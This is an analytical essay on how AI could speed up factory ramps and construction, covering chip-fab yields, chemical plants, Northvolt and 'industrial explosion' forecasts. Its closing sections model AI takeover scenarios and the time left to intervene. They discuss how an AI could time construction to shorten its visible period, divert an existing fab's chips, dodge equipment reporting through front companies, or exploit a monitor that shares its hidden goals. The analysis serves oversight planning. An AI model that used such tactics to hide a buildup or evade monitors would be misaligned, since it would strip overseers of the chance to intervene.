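| How the team gets from 0.5 to 0.1 defects per cm² | Weeks, if analysis takes two weeks | Weeks, if analysis takes one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five full loops | 60 | 50 |
| Three short loops and two full ones | 36 | 26 |
| Three full loops with better choices | 36 | 30 |

Fast analysis saves ten weeks in each of the first two rows, which is 17% of the first ramp and 28% of the second. AI analysis therefore cuts a larger share of the ramp at a fab that has already shortened its experiments.

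Short loops can't completely replace full ones. Heat from a late step may damage a layer made in an early one, and a wafer that skips the late step won't show the damage. Customers also want to see finished chips that work.

### What machine learning has improved

Chipmakers use machine learning at several points in the loop. Image classifiers sort pictures of defects, or maps of the failed chips on a wafer, into types such as scratches, rings and edge failures. Each type suggests a different cause. Virtual metrology predicts a measurement, such as the thickness of a film, from the sensor readings of the machine that made it. A fab has time to measure only some of its wafers, so predictions for the rest let engineers catch a drifting machine sooner. Other models search the processing records for the machine or setting that the bad wafers have in common.

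Accuracy figures for classification are high, but they are a poor guide to yield. Researchers often use a public collection of about 811,000 wafer maps from real production, and reported accuracies above 90% are common. About 85% of the labeled maps show no pattern, so a program that always answered "no pattern" would be right about 85% of the time. Even when a program labels a pattern correctly, engineers still have to find the cause.

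Virtual metrology has better evidence from production. The Korean memory maker SK hynix reported in 2023 that a system from Gauss Labs, a company it had founded, reduced the variation in its thin films by about a fifth and improved yield, though it did not say how much yield improved. The effect on yield would depend on how close the process was to its limits. Suppose a film's thickness follows a bell curve and the limits are two standard deviations from the target, so that 4.6% of wafers fall outside. Cutting the standard deviation by a fifth would reduce this to 1.2%. If the limits were four standard deviations away, almost no wafers would have failed before the change, so yield would barely improve.

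Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes chip equipment, published the most useful experiment for estimating ramps in *Nature* in 2023. They measured how many trials people and algorithms need by having them compete to develop an etching step on a simulated machine at the lowest cost. The engineers did better at the start, when they had to find roughly the right settings, and the algorithms did better at the end, when the tolerances were tight. Having an expert start and an algorithm finish halved the cost compared with the expert alone.

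That test covered one step on a simulated machine and measured cost rather than time. But the algorithms started with no knowledge of etching. A 2026 language model has been trained on textbooks about it, so it might also help with the early part, where the engineers did better than the algorithms.

### Two fab ramps in 2026

Intel's newest production process, 18A, shows how hard it is to follow a ramp from outside. In late 2025, an Intel executive said yields had been improving for seven or eight months and were rising by around 7% a month, according to Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress*. In May 2026, the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, put the rise at 7 to 8% a month, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026). In July, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) relayed a market report of an 85% yield, but in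 November Tan said the yield was "now at 70%", according to Rojas's *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (2026).

The yield probably didn't fall by 15 percentage points between July and November. The July figure was a rumour, and Tan didn't say which measure of yield he meant. It is also unclear whether the monthly rate of 7% was relative or in percentage points. Seven percentage points a month would add up to 84 points in a year, more than the 70% yield itself, so either the rate was relative or it slowed down. At a relative 7% a month, yield grows 2.25 times in a year, so 70% in November 2026 would mean about 31% a year earlier.

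Even a reliable yield figure of 70% would be hard to compare with another company's, because the defect density it implies depends on chip size. By the simple formula, a 70% yield means 0.36 defects per square centimetre for a 1 cm² chip and 0.045 for an 8 cm² chip.

Output is a better guide. Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) reports that 18A output rose more than 50% in the second quarter and ended about 25% above target, and that the cost of the main notebook chip had halved since January. Intel credits better yields, shorter cycle times and more wafers started, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Its foundry business still lost $2.1 billion that quarter, and *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a $1.9 billion loss in the next.

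TrendForce's *Intel Says 18A May Reach Strong Margins by 2027* (2026) reported that Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, expects yields that support strong margins by the end of 2027 and says the company is ahead of schedule. That would be around two years after the first 18A products, at the upper end of the one to two years that TSMC's chief executive gave for a ramp. Zinsner also says yields improved dramatically after Intel began sharing more manufacturing data with its suppliers. Sharing data doesn't require AI, but AI that looks for the causes of yield problems across a whole fab would need the same access.

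TSMC's first Arizona fab was easier to ramp up because it copied a process that already worked in Taiwan. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that the head of TSMC's US business had said the fab's early yield was about four percentage points higher than that of comparable fabs in Taiwan. By December 2026, the fab was supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026).

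Yet the fab was still ramping up in July 2026, as Chen reported. Copying seems to have removed much of the need to learn about defects, and the remaining work was probably adding machines, staff and orders. AI that finds the causes of defects would do little to speed that up.

### Chemical plants that stayed below capacity

A chip factory's yield usually keeps rising, but a chemical plant's output can level off well below design capacity. Of the 43 plants for which Merrow and colleagues had production data, 22 were making less than 85% of their design capacity in the second half-year after start-up, and nearly a quarter were making 50% or less. Average output was around 40% of design capacity in the first three months and about 63% in months seven to nine, with little improvement in the next three months. (A table in the same study gives a higher average, 72%, for months seven to twelve.)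 A plant that still worked badly after a year was unlikely to get much better unless its owner rebuilt part of it, and some owners permanently lowered the output they expected instead.

Four features, all of which an owner could judge early in the project, explained about 90% of the differences between plants.

| Feature of the plant | Effect on output in months 7 to 12, in points of design capacity |
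|---|---|
| Each process step that was new to commercial use | −9.7 |
| Each 10% of the heat and material calculations that used data from earlier plants | +3.3 |
| Each point of difficulty with waste during development, on a scale of 0 to 5 | −4.1 |
| Handling mainly solids | −17.9 |

Engineers size a plant's equipment using calculations of the heat and material flowing through each step. If the first step is new, they have to guess what will arrive at all the later ones. Solids flow less predictably than liquids and gases, and they cause trouble by clogging pipes, wearing out valves and varying from load to load.

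The model predicts 57% of design capacity for a plant that handles solids, has two new steps, scores 2 for waste, and has earlier data for half of its calculations. If the owner builds the plant again, with no new steps and earlier data for every calculation, the prediction rises to 93%. Plants without new steps actually averaged 94% of design capacity, while the others averaged 66%.

The model would probably do worse on other plants, because Merrow and colleagues picked its four features from more than twenty candidates and checked its accuracy on the same 43 plants. Those plants also date from the 1960s and 1970s, before engineers had modern simulation. Still, the study found no trend towards better performance over the roughly 15 years it covered. Inexperience with a process hurt performance, but the study found no link between performance and a plant's size or total cost.

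### A battery factory that failed to ramp

Northvolt's factory in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, combined several of these risks. Battery makers mix powders into a paste, spread it on metal foil, dry it, press it, cut it and seal it into cells with a liquid. They then charge each cell slowly for the first time and store it for days or weeks to see whether it loses charge. Small variations in the paste or the coating can ruin a cell, but the defect may not show up until the end of this process.

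Northvolt was a new company with a new workforce, and it also tried to make its own cathode material, which most battery makers buy. It produced its first cell in December 2021, but in 2023 it made less than 1% of the 16 gigawatt-hours a year planned for its first stage. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in June 2024, partly because of the delays, and Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025.

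Northvolt also had heavy debts and was planning factories in other countries, so the ramp was not its only problem. But at the end of 2023, two years after the first cell, the building and machines were in place and the factory was producing almost none of its planned output.

### How much experience AI could replace

A sceptic would say that AI can't get through a ramp by calculation alone because nobody has a complete model of how plasma, dust and heat act on the billions of tiny structures inside the machines. An AI trained on one machine may be wrong about the next, and the only way to find out is to run wafers.

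Much of the knowledge is also unwritten. An experienced operator of a coating line may notice from the sound of a pump that the paste is too thick, then adjust a valve without recording it, which leaves AI with no data to learn from. Cameras and extra sensors could capture some of this knowledge, but only once a skilled operator is running the line, and a new company lacks skilled operators.

Some feedback is slow even when few experiments are needed. To learn whether a battery will last for a thousand charges, engineers have to charge it many times. Chipmakers test chips at high temperature to age them faster, but the tests still take weeks, and heat doesn't speed up every kind of failure equally.

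Optimists can reply that even an incomplete model saves experiments if it rules out more bad ideas than the engineers would. The Lam experiment supports this argument, and the newest chip processes support it more weakly. Intel says that defects in 14A, its next process, are falling faster than they did in 18A. *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes Intel's finance chief as saying that the company has not seen such progress since 22nm, a process from the early 2010s. *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC's future A14 process is also ahead of where its predecessor, N2, was at the same stage. Neither company has said how much AI contributed, and if 22nm did progress as well, it did so without today's AI.

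The optimists' better argument is that an owner who copies a proven plant avoids much of the learning. The Arizona yields and the 94% that RAND found for plants without new steps both support this. Intel built fabs this way for decades under a policy called Copy Exactly, which required new sites to match the original down to the settings of each machine. AI could help by checking thousands of settings against the original and flagging any that differ.

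However, copying requires knowledge of an existing plant. TSMC could send its process and hundreds of experienced engineers from Taiwan to Arizona, while a newcomer such as Musk's Terafab would have to buy that knowledge or work it out again. The copier also has to install the same machines, even if the wait for them is long, and loses the chance to improve the design. The sceptic's case is stronger for the first plant of its kind than for the tenth, when the physics is largely settled and most of the ramp is installing equipment, hiring and training.

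After 100 days of commissioning, the invented plant from the earlier sections has nearly nine months left for the ramp. Software that only reads test results faster would save about six weeks, at the 1.2-fold speedup of the first example. If AI halved the number of experiments and experiments set the pace, the ramp would shorten by more than four months, compared with the 3.6 months saved by a tenfold speedup of the design work.

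## Forecasts of much faster building and the time left to intervene

Forecasts of how much AI will speed up building range from cutting an ordinary construction schedule by a quarter to doubling the number of robots and factories every few months. The low forecasts assume that people will keep doing most of the physical work, while in the high ones machines do all of it.

### A quarter off the schedule

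In September 2026, the builder Suffolk and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Construction in the age of AI*, a white paper on six areas where AI could help: design automation, offsite manufacturing, permitting, scheduling, skilled labour and subcontracting, and supply chain and procurement (Quirke, 2026, *The six construction domains ripest for AI improvement*). Using AI in all six could shorten projects by 22 to 25% and cut costs by 17 to 20%, according to *Suffolk, MIT detail where AI can shave costs and schedules in construction* (Thibault, 2026).

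These savings come from a calculation. Nobody has measured them on finished projects, and some of the inputs may be opinions. MIT Media Lab's *Lever Interdependencies First Step* (2026) reports a survey in which 47 people ranked the areas that AI would affect most. Its six areas are nearly the same as those in the calculation, but it doesn't mention Suffolk, so the survey may belong to separate work. Of the 47 people, 21 were experts in design automation and none were experts in dealings between general contractors and subcontractors, who do most of the work on site.

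Cutting the hypothetical plant's 48-month schedule by 22 to 25% would leave 36 to 37.4 months, a speedup of about 1.3 times. But equipment delivery, commissioning and ramp-up alone take 42 months, so AI would have to shorten at least one of these steps too. A saving of a quarter is more plausible for an office block, because its builder rarely waits years for equipment.

Builders do not seem close to such savings yet. Quirke (2026) reported in October, in *‘Not being used to reduce labour’*, that Kenny Ingram of the software company IFS had seen no real evidence of companies using AI to reduce labour. One very large builder that Ingram spoke to tried to automate procurement with AI agents, failed, and had to recruit procurement staff for its sites.

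The industry's history is also discouraging. Potter (2025), of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, cites estimates that construction productivity grew by a factor of only 1.1 between 1947 and 2010, against 8.6 in manufacturing. Potter mainly blames improvements that save work in one place but add costs in another. Productivity is different from speed, though, and Taiwanese crews already build fabs 1.85 times faster than American ones, so a speedup of 1.3 is well within what builders can do.

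### Longer waits for larger projects

Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that lead times for AI's own infrastructure would get longer, because each large increase in computing power requires a slower kind of project.

| What a lab has to do to get more computing power | Investment | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
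| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Going from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold steps and adds four to five years, or about a year per step. Elsewhere in the same essay, the figure is eight months per step, and four months is "plausible". Investors want to see what one step earns before they pay for the next, so they wait longer each time. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the total would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. With the delays, Epoch AI expected it to reach that level around 2035.

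Epoch AI considered several ways to shorten the waits, including a government crash programme, permit applications filed before funding is secured, and robots on building sites. It doubts these measures would be enough to prevent a slowdown. It did not calculate the effect of automation, which it called very speculative.

The lead times for fabs and power stations are consistent with the industry's own figures. Investors' caution is a weaker reason to expect building to stay slow, because a company, government or AI that was sure of its plans could order everything in the supply chain together. It would then face the long lead time once rather than at every step.

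### What intelligence can't hurry

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a more general reason for delay in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He argues that extra intelligence may add little if everything else stays the same, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He says AI is limited by the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complicated to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. For example, an engineer who has to wait ten weeks for a test wafer is limited by the speed of the physical world, however clever the engineer is.

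Amodei still expects AI to do 50 to 100 years' worth of biology in five to ten years, a speedup of about ten times in a field full of slow experiments. He thinks intelligence gradually makes it possible to get around the other limits. Engineers did this when they invented short loops to avoid processing a whole wafer. Factories may have fewer such workarounds than biology, since a design that avoids one scarce machine often needs another.

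The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from developing useful products and from the spread of those products through the economy, which depends on how fast people and organisations change. They give the example of electric motors in factories, where owners who only replaced a steam engine with one big motor gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which would include most of commissioning.

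Binder replies that slow adoption can delay an industrial boom but not prevent it, and that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains. Thousands of separate contractors with paper archives will probably adopt AI about as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but a single owner that designs, finances and builds its own plants could move much faster. The single-owner case matters more for a dangerous buildup.

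### Ten times the output, then a doubling every year

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, gives the most detailed argument that AI could make building far faster. In their scenario, AI first directs human workers, then AI-controlled robots replace those workers, and eventually very small machines build almost anything. They describe the paper as a rough note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

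For the first stage, Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains.

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (office workers who switch to manual jobs) = 12, or about 10

A shorter version of *The Industrial Explosion* puts the length of this stage at a few years. Some evidence supports each factor. For example, the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. But the factors overlap. Top firms often have good workers, so multiplying the factors counts that advantage twice. Top firms may also own better machines, which AI guidance through an earpiece can't supply.

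Existing machines also limit total output. In Part 1 of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates how fast US industry could reproduce itself if it put all its output into growth. If every plant ran every hour of the week, with no stops even for maintenance, the growth rate would be about 2.3 times as high as at today's level of use. Unless AI also finds much better processes, most of a tenfold rise in output would therefore have to come from new plants, which have lead times.

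The second stage assumes that AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra disagree about how soon that will matter outside the laboratory. Under this assumption, Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long it would take to double the number of robots and robot factories.

One method compares the value factories add each year with what they are worth. US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. The note prints these figures in billions, which must be an error for trillions. If all of that added value went into new factories, the stock would double in 5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less by assuming that AI managers would make the plants two to four times as productive, which is a judgement about how good the AI would be and doesn't come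 from the data.

The other method is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, twice as productively as the average person, would do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar then explain why five months is too short. The $100,000 covers the use of an existing factory, and owners normally spread the cost of a factory over about ten years. If the number of robots had to double every year, each factory would have to earn back its cost ten times faster. Owners would also have to build the factories in weeks instead of one to two years, which Davidson and Hadshar call a 50-fold speedup. They expect building this fast to carry very large cost penalties and probably to require significant new technology. These corrections raise the estimate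 to between one and two years, and assuming that AI does the office work lowers it to about one year.

No phase of a project has shown anything near a 50-fold speedup, though some single tasks done on a computer have. The five-month figure is best read as an estimate of what would happen if factories took no time to build. Even the one-year estimate is at the fast end of what Davidson and Hadshar expect, since they conclude that the first doublings would take "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

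Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output can't grow much above its current trend until new factories open. Production of all robot types combined now doubles about every three years. The main shortage is of precision reducers, compact gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong joint movement. Their supply limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output, though Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise that limit. Reaching 500,000 a year would take about five doublings, or five years at one doubling a year and fifteen at the current pace for all robots.

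For the last stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that doublings could eventually take days or weeks. Their evidence is that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Self-copying at that speed is therefore physically possible, but nobody has designed a machine that does it, so the comparison is weak evidence about the next ten years.

### Fast growth with slow construction

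Long lead times seem to rule out an economy that doubles every year. Binder's series shows that they might not.

Binder uses the lag, the average time between spending money on a plant and getting output from it. The lag is roughly half the construction time, because owners spend some of the money early and some just before the plant opens. The table gives his growth rates as doubling times for a fully automated economy that runs its plants day and night, with a lag of about five weeks for equipment.

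| Average lag for buildings and other structures | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| None | 11 months |
| 3 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 13 months |
| 1 year | 14 months |
| 2 years | 17 months |

If the owner of the hypothetical plant spends the money evenly over 24 months of building, the average dollar is spent 12 months before building ends, and commissioning and ramp add another 12. This gives the two-year lag in the bottom row. An economy made up entirely of such plants could still double in about a year and a half, because new plants would keep opening while others were under construction.

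Binder uses a lag of six months for structures, which corresponds to a construction time of one year. He notes that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, although most factories take one to two years. After allowing for costlier mining and energy, he gets a doubling time of between nine months and 1.2 years. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and production methods from as far back as 1947, which shortens the doubling time to four to eight months. Binder warns there that construction lags matter more as growth gets faster.

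The model describes an economy already reorganized for growth, in which machinery makes up 17.1% of US output, compared with 1.1% today. Such an economy would have enough turbine factories to avoid today's five-year queue for gas turbines, but someone would first have to build those factories, with today's lead times. Binder's estimate for electricity reflects this, with generation taking about four years to double and then only two to double again.

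Chip production might limit growth for longer. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thinks leading-edge chip production could plausibly be the main bottleneck, since doubling it every year with today's technology could be tricky, but still expects fast growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, think that such "weak links", tasks that hold back everything that depends on them, would slow the growth explosion. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This applies to tasks that more people can share, but extra workers wouldn't relieve a shortage of machines that only one company knows how to make, at least until others learn.

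### What wartime factories did

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, avoids the wait for new factories by having existing ones converted. In the scenario, superintelligent AIs in the US and China take charge of special economic zones in 2028. Converted factories produce robots, which help to build better factories, which make better robots. The conversions go slightly faster than the fastest of the Second World War, when carmakers switched to making planes and tanks. *AI 2027* adds that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year.

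Wartime companies moved quickly when they had a factory, trained workers and a finished design. The US carmaker Packard agreed in September 1940 to build the British Merlin aircraft engine and had the first ones running by August 1941. Although Packard already made engines and had its own machinists, it spent months redrawing the British plans for American methods.

New plants took longer. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber factory near Detroit in spring 1941, made few bombers in 1942, and reached a rate of one an hour only in 1944. That took about three years, even with all the money and priority a wartime government could give. Much of the delay came while production was ramping up, because Ford had to train tens of thousands of people and the air force kept changing the bomber.

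The largest speedup came from repeating a simple product. The first Liberty ship, a plain cargo vessel, took about eight months to build. American yards went on to build some 2,700 ships to almost the same design from prefabricated sections, and the average time fell to around six weeks, nearly six times faster. The designers chose an old-fashioned steam engine because the navy needed the turbines, which spared them a long wait. Data centre owners do much the same today when they choose small gas turbines. Haste and new welding methods caused some of the Liberty ships' hulls to crack, and a few broke in two.

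The government made much of this possible by stopping the production of civilian cars in early 1942, rationing steel, paying for new plants and promising to buy what they made. Those promises removed the fear of overcapacity that now keeps transformer makers cautious. An AI company can pay for some of these measures, but it can't order a carmaker to stop making cars.

The comparison therefore supports fast conversion for robots much better than for chips. A humanoid robot has motors, batteries and metal parts like a car's, so a car factory with a proven robot design might switch in about a year. A car plant can't be converted into a chip fab in a similar way, because it lacks the cleanroom, the lithography machines and the people who know how to run them.

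### How long the work would be visible

Davidson and Hadshar point out that many routes to an AI takeover require new physical infrastructure, so faster building could bring a takeover sooner. How much warning people would have depends on which part of a project gets faster.

In the 48-month example, crews break ground in month 12 and the plant reaches full output 36 months later. When AI makes design and permitting ten times faster, the plant is finished 5.4 months sooner, in month 42.6. Crews could then break ground in month 1.2, but the building would be finished before its machines were ready. A builder who wanted to save money or avoid attention would start in month 6.6, so that the building and machines were ready together. The time from ground-breaking to full output would still be 36 months, and all the time AI saved would come from work that isn't visible to satellites.

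The next table assumes that the builder always times the work this way.

| What AI makes faster | Whole project, in months | From equipment order to full output | From ground-breaking to full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 42 | 36 |
| Design and permitting, ten times | 42.6 | 42 | 36 |
| The same, plus commissioning and ramp, twice | 36.6 | 36 | 30 |
| The same, plus building, twice | 36.6 | 36 | 18 |
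| Everything except the equipment, ten times | 31.8 | 31.2 | 3.6 |

Using robot labour to build twice as fast doesn't finish the plant any sooner, but it cuts the visible period from 30 months to 18. That would greatly help an AI that wanted to give people as little warning as possible.

To become independent of people, an AI would need a chain of mines, power stations, chemical works and repair shops as well as a single plant, each with its own lead time. If it could build them all at once, the total time would be the lead time of the slowest, but if it needed robots from one plant to build the next, the lead times would add up and people would have longer to intervene than the table suggests.

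Growth in robot numbers gives another rough measure of the time left to intervene. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed in early 2025, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Growing from 100,000 to ten million, a number in line with Cotra's picture of a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots, would take 6.6 doublings. That is almost 20 years at the current pace of one doubling every three years, 6.6 years at one a year, and under three years at one every five months. Much of that time would pass before anyone took notice, because at one doubling a year, only an eighth of the robots would exist three years before the total reached ten million.

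### Why the window could be shorter

Permit applications normally give some warning before anyone clears the land. In the original example, the owner applies in month 6, 42 months before full output. With ten times faster permitting and a well-timed start, the owner could apply in month 6 and break ground in month 6.6, so the application would come only 36.6 months before full output. If a government waived permits to attract the plant, there would be no application to give warning.

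The time left to intervene can also run out before the plant reaches full output. If building takes 24 months and commissioning takes 100 days, the first product appears about 27 months after ground-breaking, nine months before full output. An AI that needed chips only for its own repairs might manage with a small part of the planned output. Similarly, the time to intervene can run out before a data centre is complete, because data centres can open hall by hall.

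An AI could avoid new construction by taking over existing plants. If it could direct a fab's production schedule, it could send more chips to its own data centres without any change visible in satellite images. Converting a car factory would leave more traces, such as new machines arriving and old ones leaving, but these might not look unusual because carmakers regularly retool for new models.

The hardest objection to answer is that people may see the construction and still not try to stop it. Companies already announce their data centres and invite politicians to the ground-breaking. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, governments welcome the robot zones because they produce wealth and weapons. By early 2030 the robots have filled the zones and spread further, and later that year the AI kills nearly everyone. The construction is visible for about two years, but people have no agreed reason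 to stop it. Binder makes a similar point without assuming a hostile AI. He expects that someone would always allow robot factories, because a country that forbade them would fall behind one that didn't.

A long construction time helps people intervene only if they can tell a dangerous buildup from an ordinary commercial one, or are willing to stop both. A chip factory looks the same from above no matter who its chips are for. AI Impacts is right that factories are easier to see than an AI's goals, but officials who were unsure about those goals would probably hesitate to close a factory that employed thousands of people and broke no law.

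### Overseers with AI of their own

The overseers would have AI as well. It could compare permit applications, satellite images, power contracts and customs records from thousands of sites each day, and flag any plant that uses more electricity than its stated purpose requires. It could also help inspectors infer a half-built plant's purpose from its pipes and foundations.

Amdahl's law also limits how much AI can speed up oversight. Suppose overseers take six months to recognise a dangerous buildup and governments take another twelve to agree on a response. Of the 36 months in which the buildup is visible, 18 remain for action. If AI makes recognition ten times faster, 23.4 months remain, but agreement still takes twelve months because someone has to persuade ministers, courts and allied governments. Governments could save more time by agreeing in advance which findings would lead them to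 halt construction.

The overseers would also need an AI they could trust. If the monitoring system were a copy of the model behind the buildup, or had learned the same hidden goals, it might leave out the most important site. Using models from several developers and having people check a sample of sites would lower that risk but slow the monitoring somewhat.

When everything except the equipment is ten times faster, the builder spends 3.6 months on site. A government that needs a year to decide will act too late if it waits for ground-breaking. But the equipment order still comes 31 months before full output. Lithography machines, large turbines and big transformers come from a handful of makers, so governments could require those makers to report each buyer and site. An AI could try to evade this with second-hand machines, front companies or smaller equipment, but it would have to build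 the plant from scarcer or less suitable parts.
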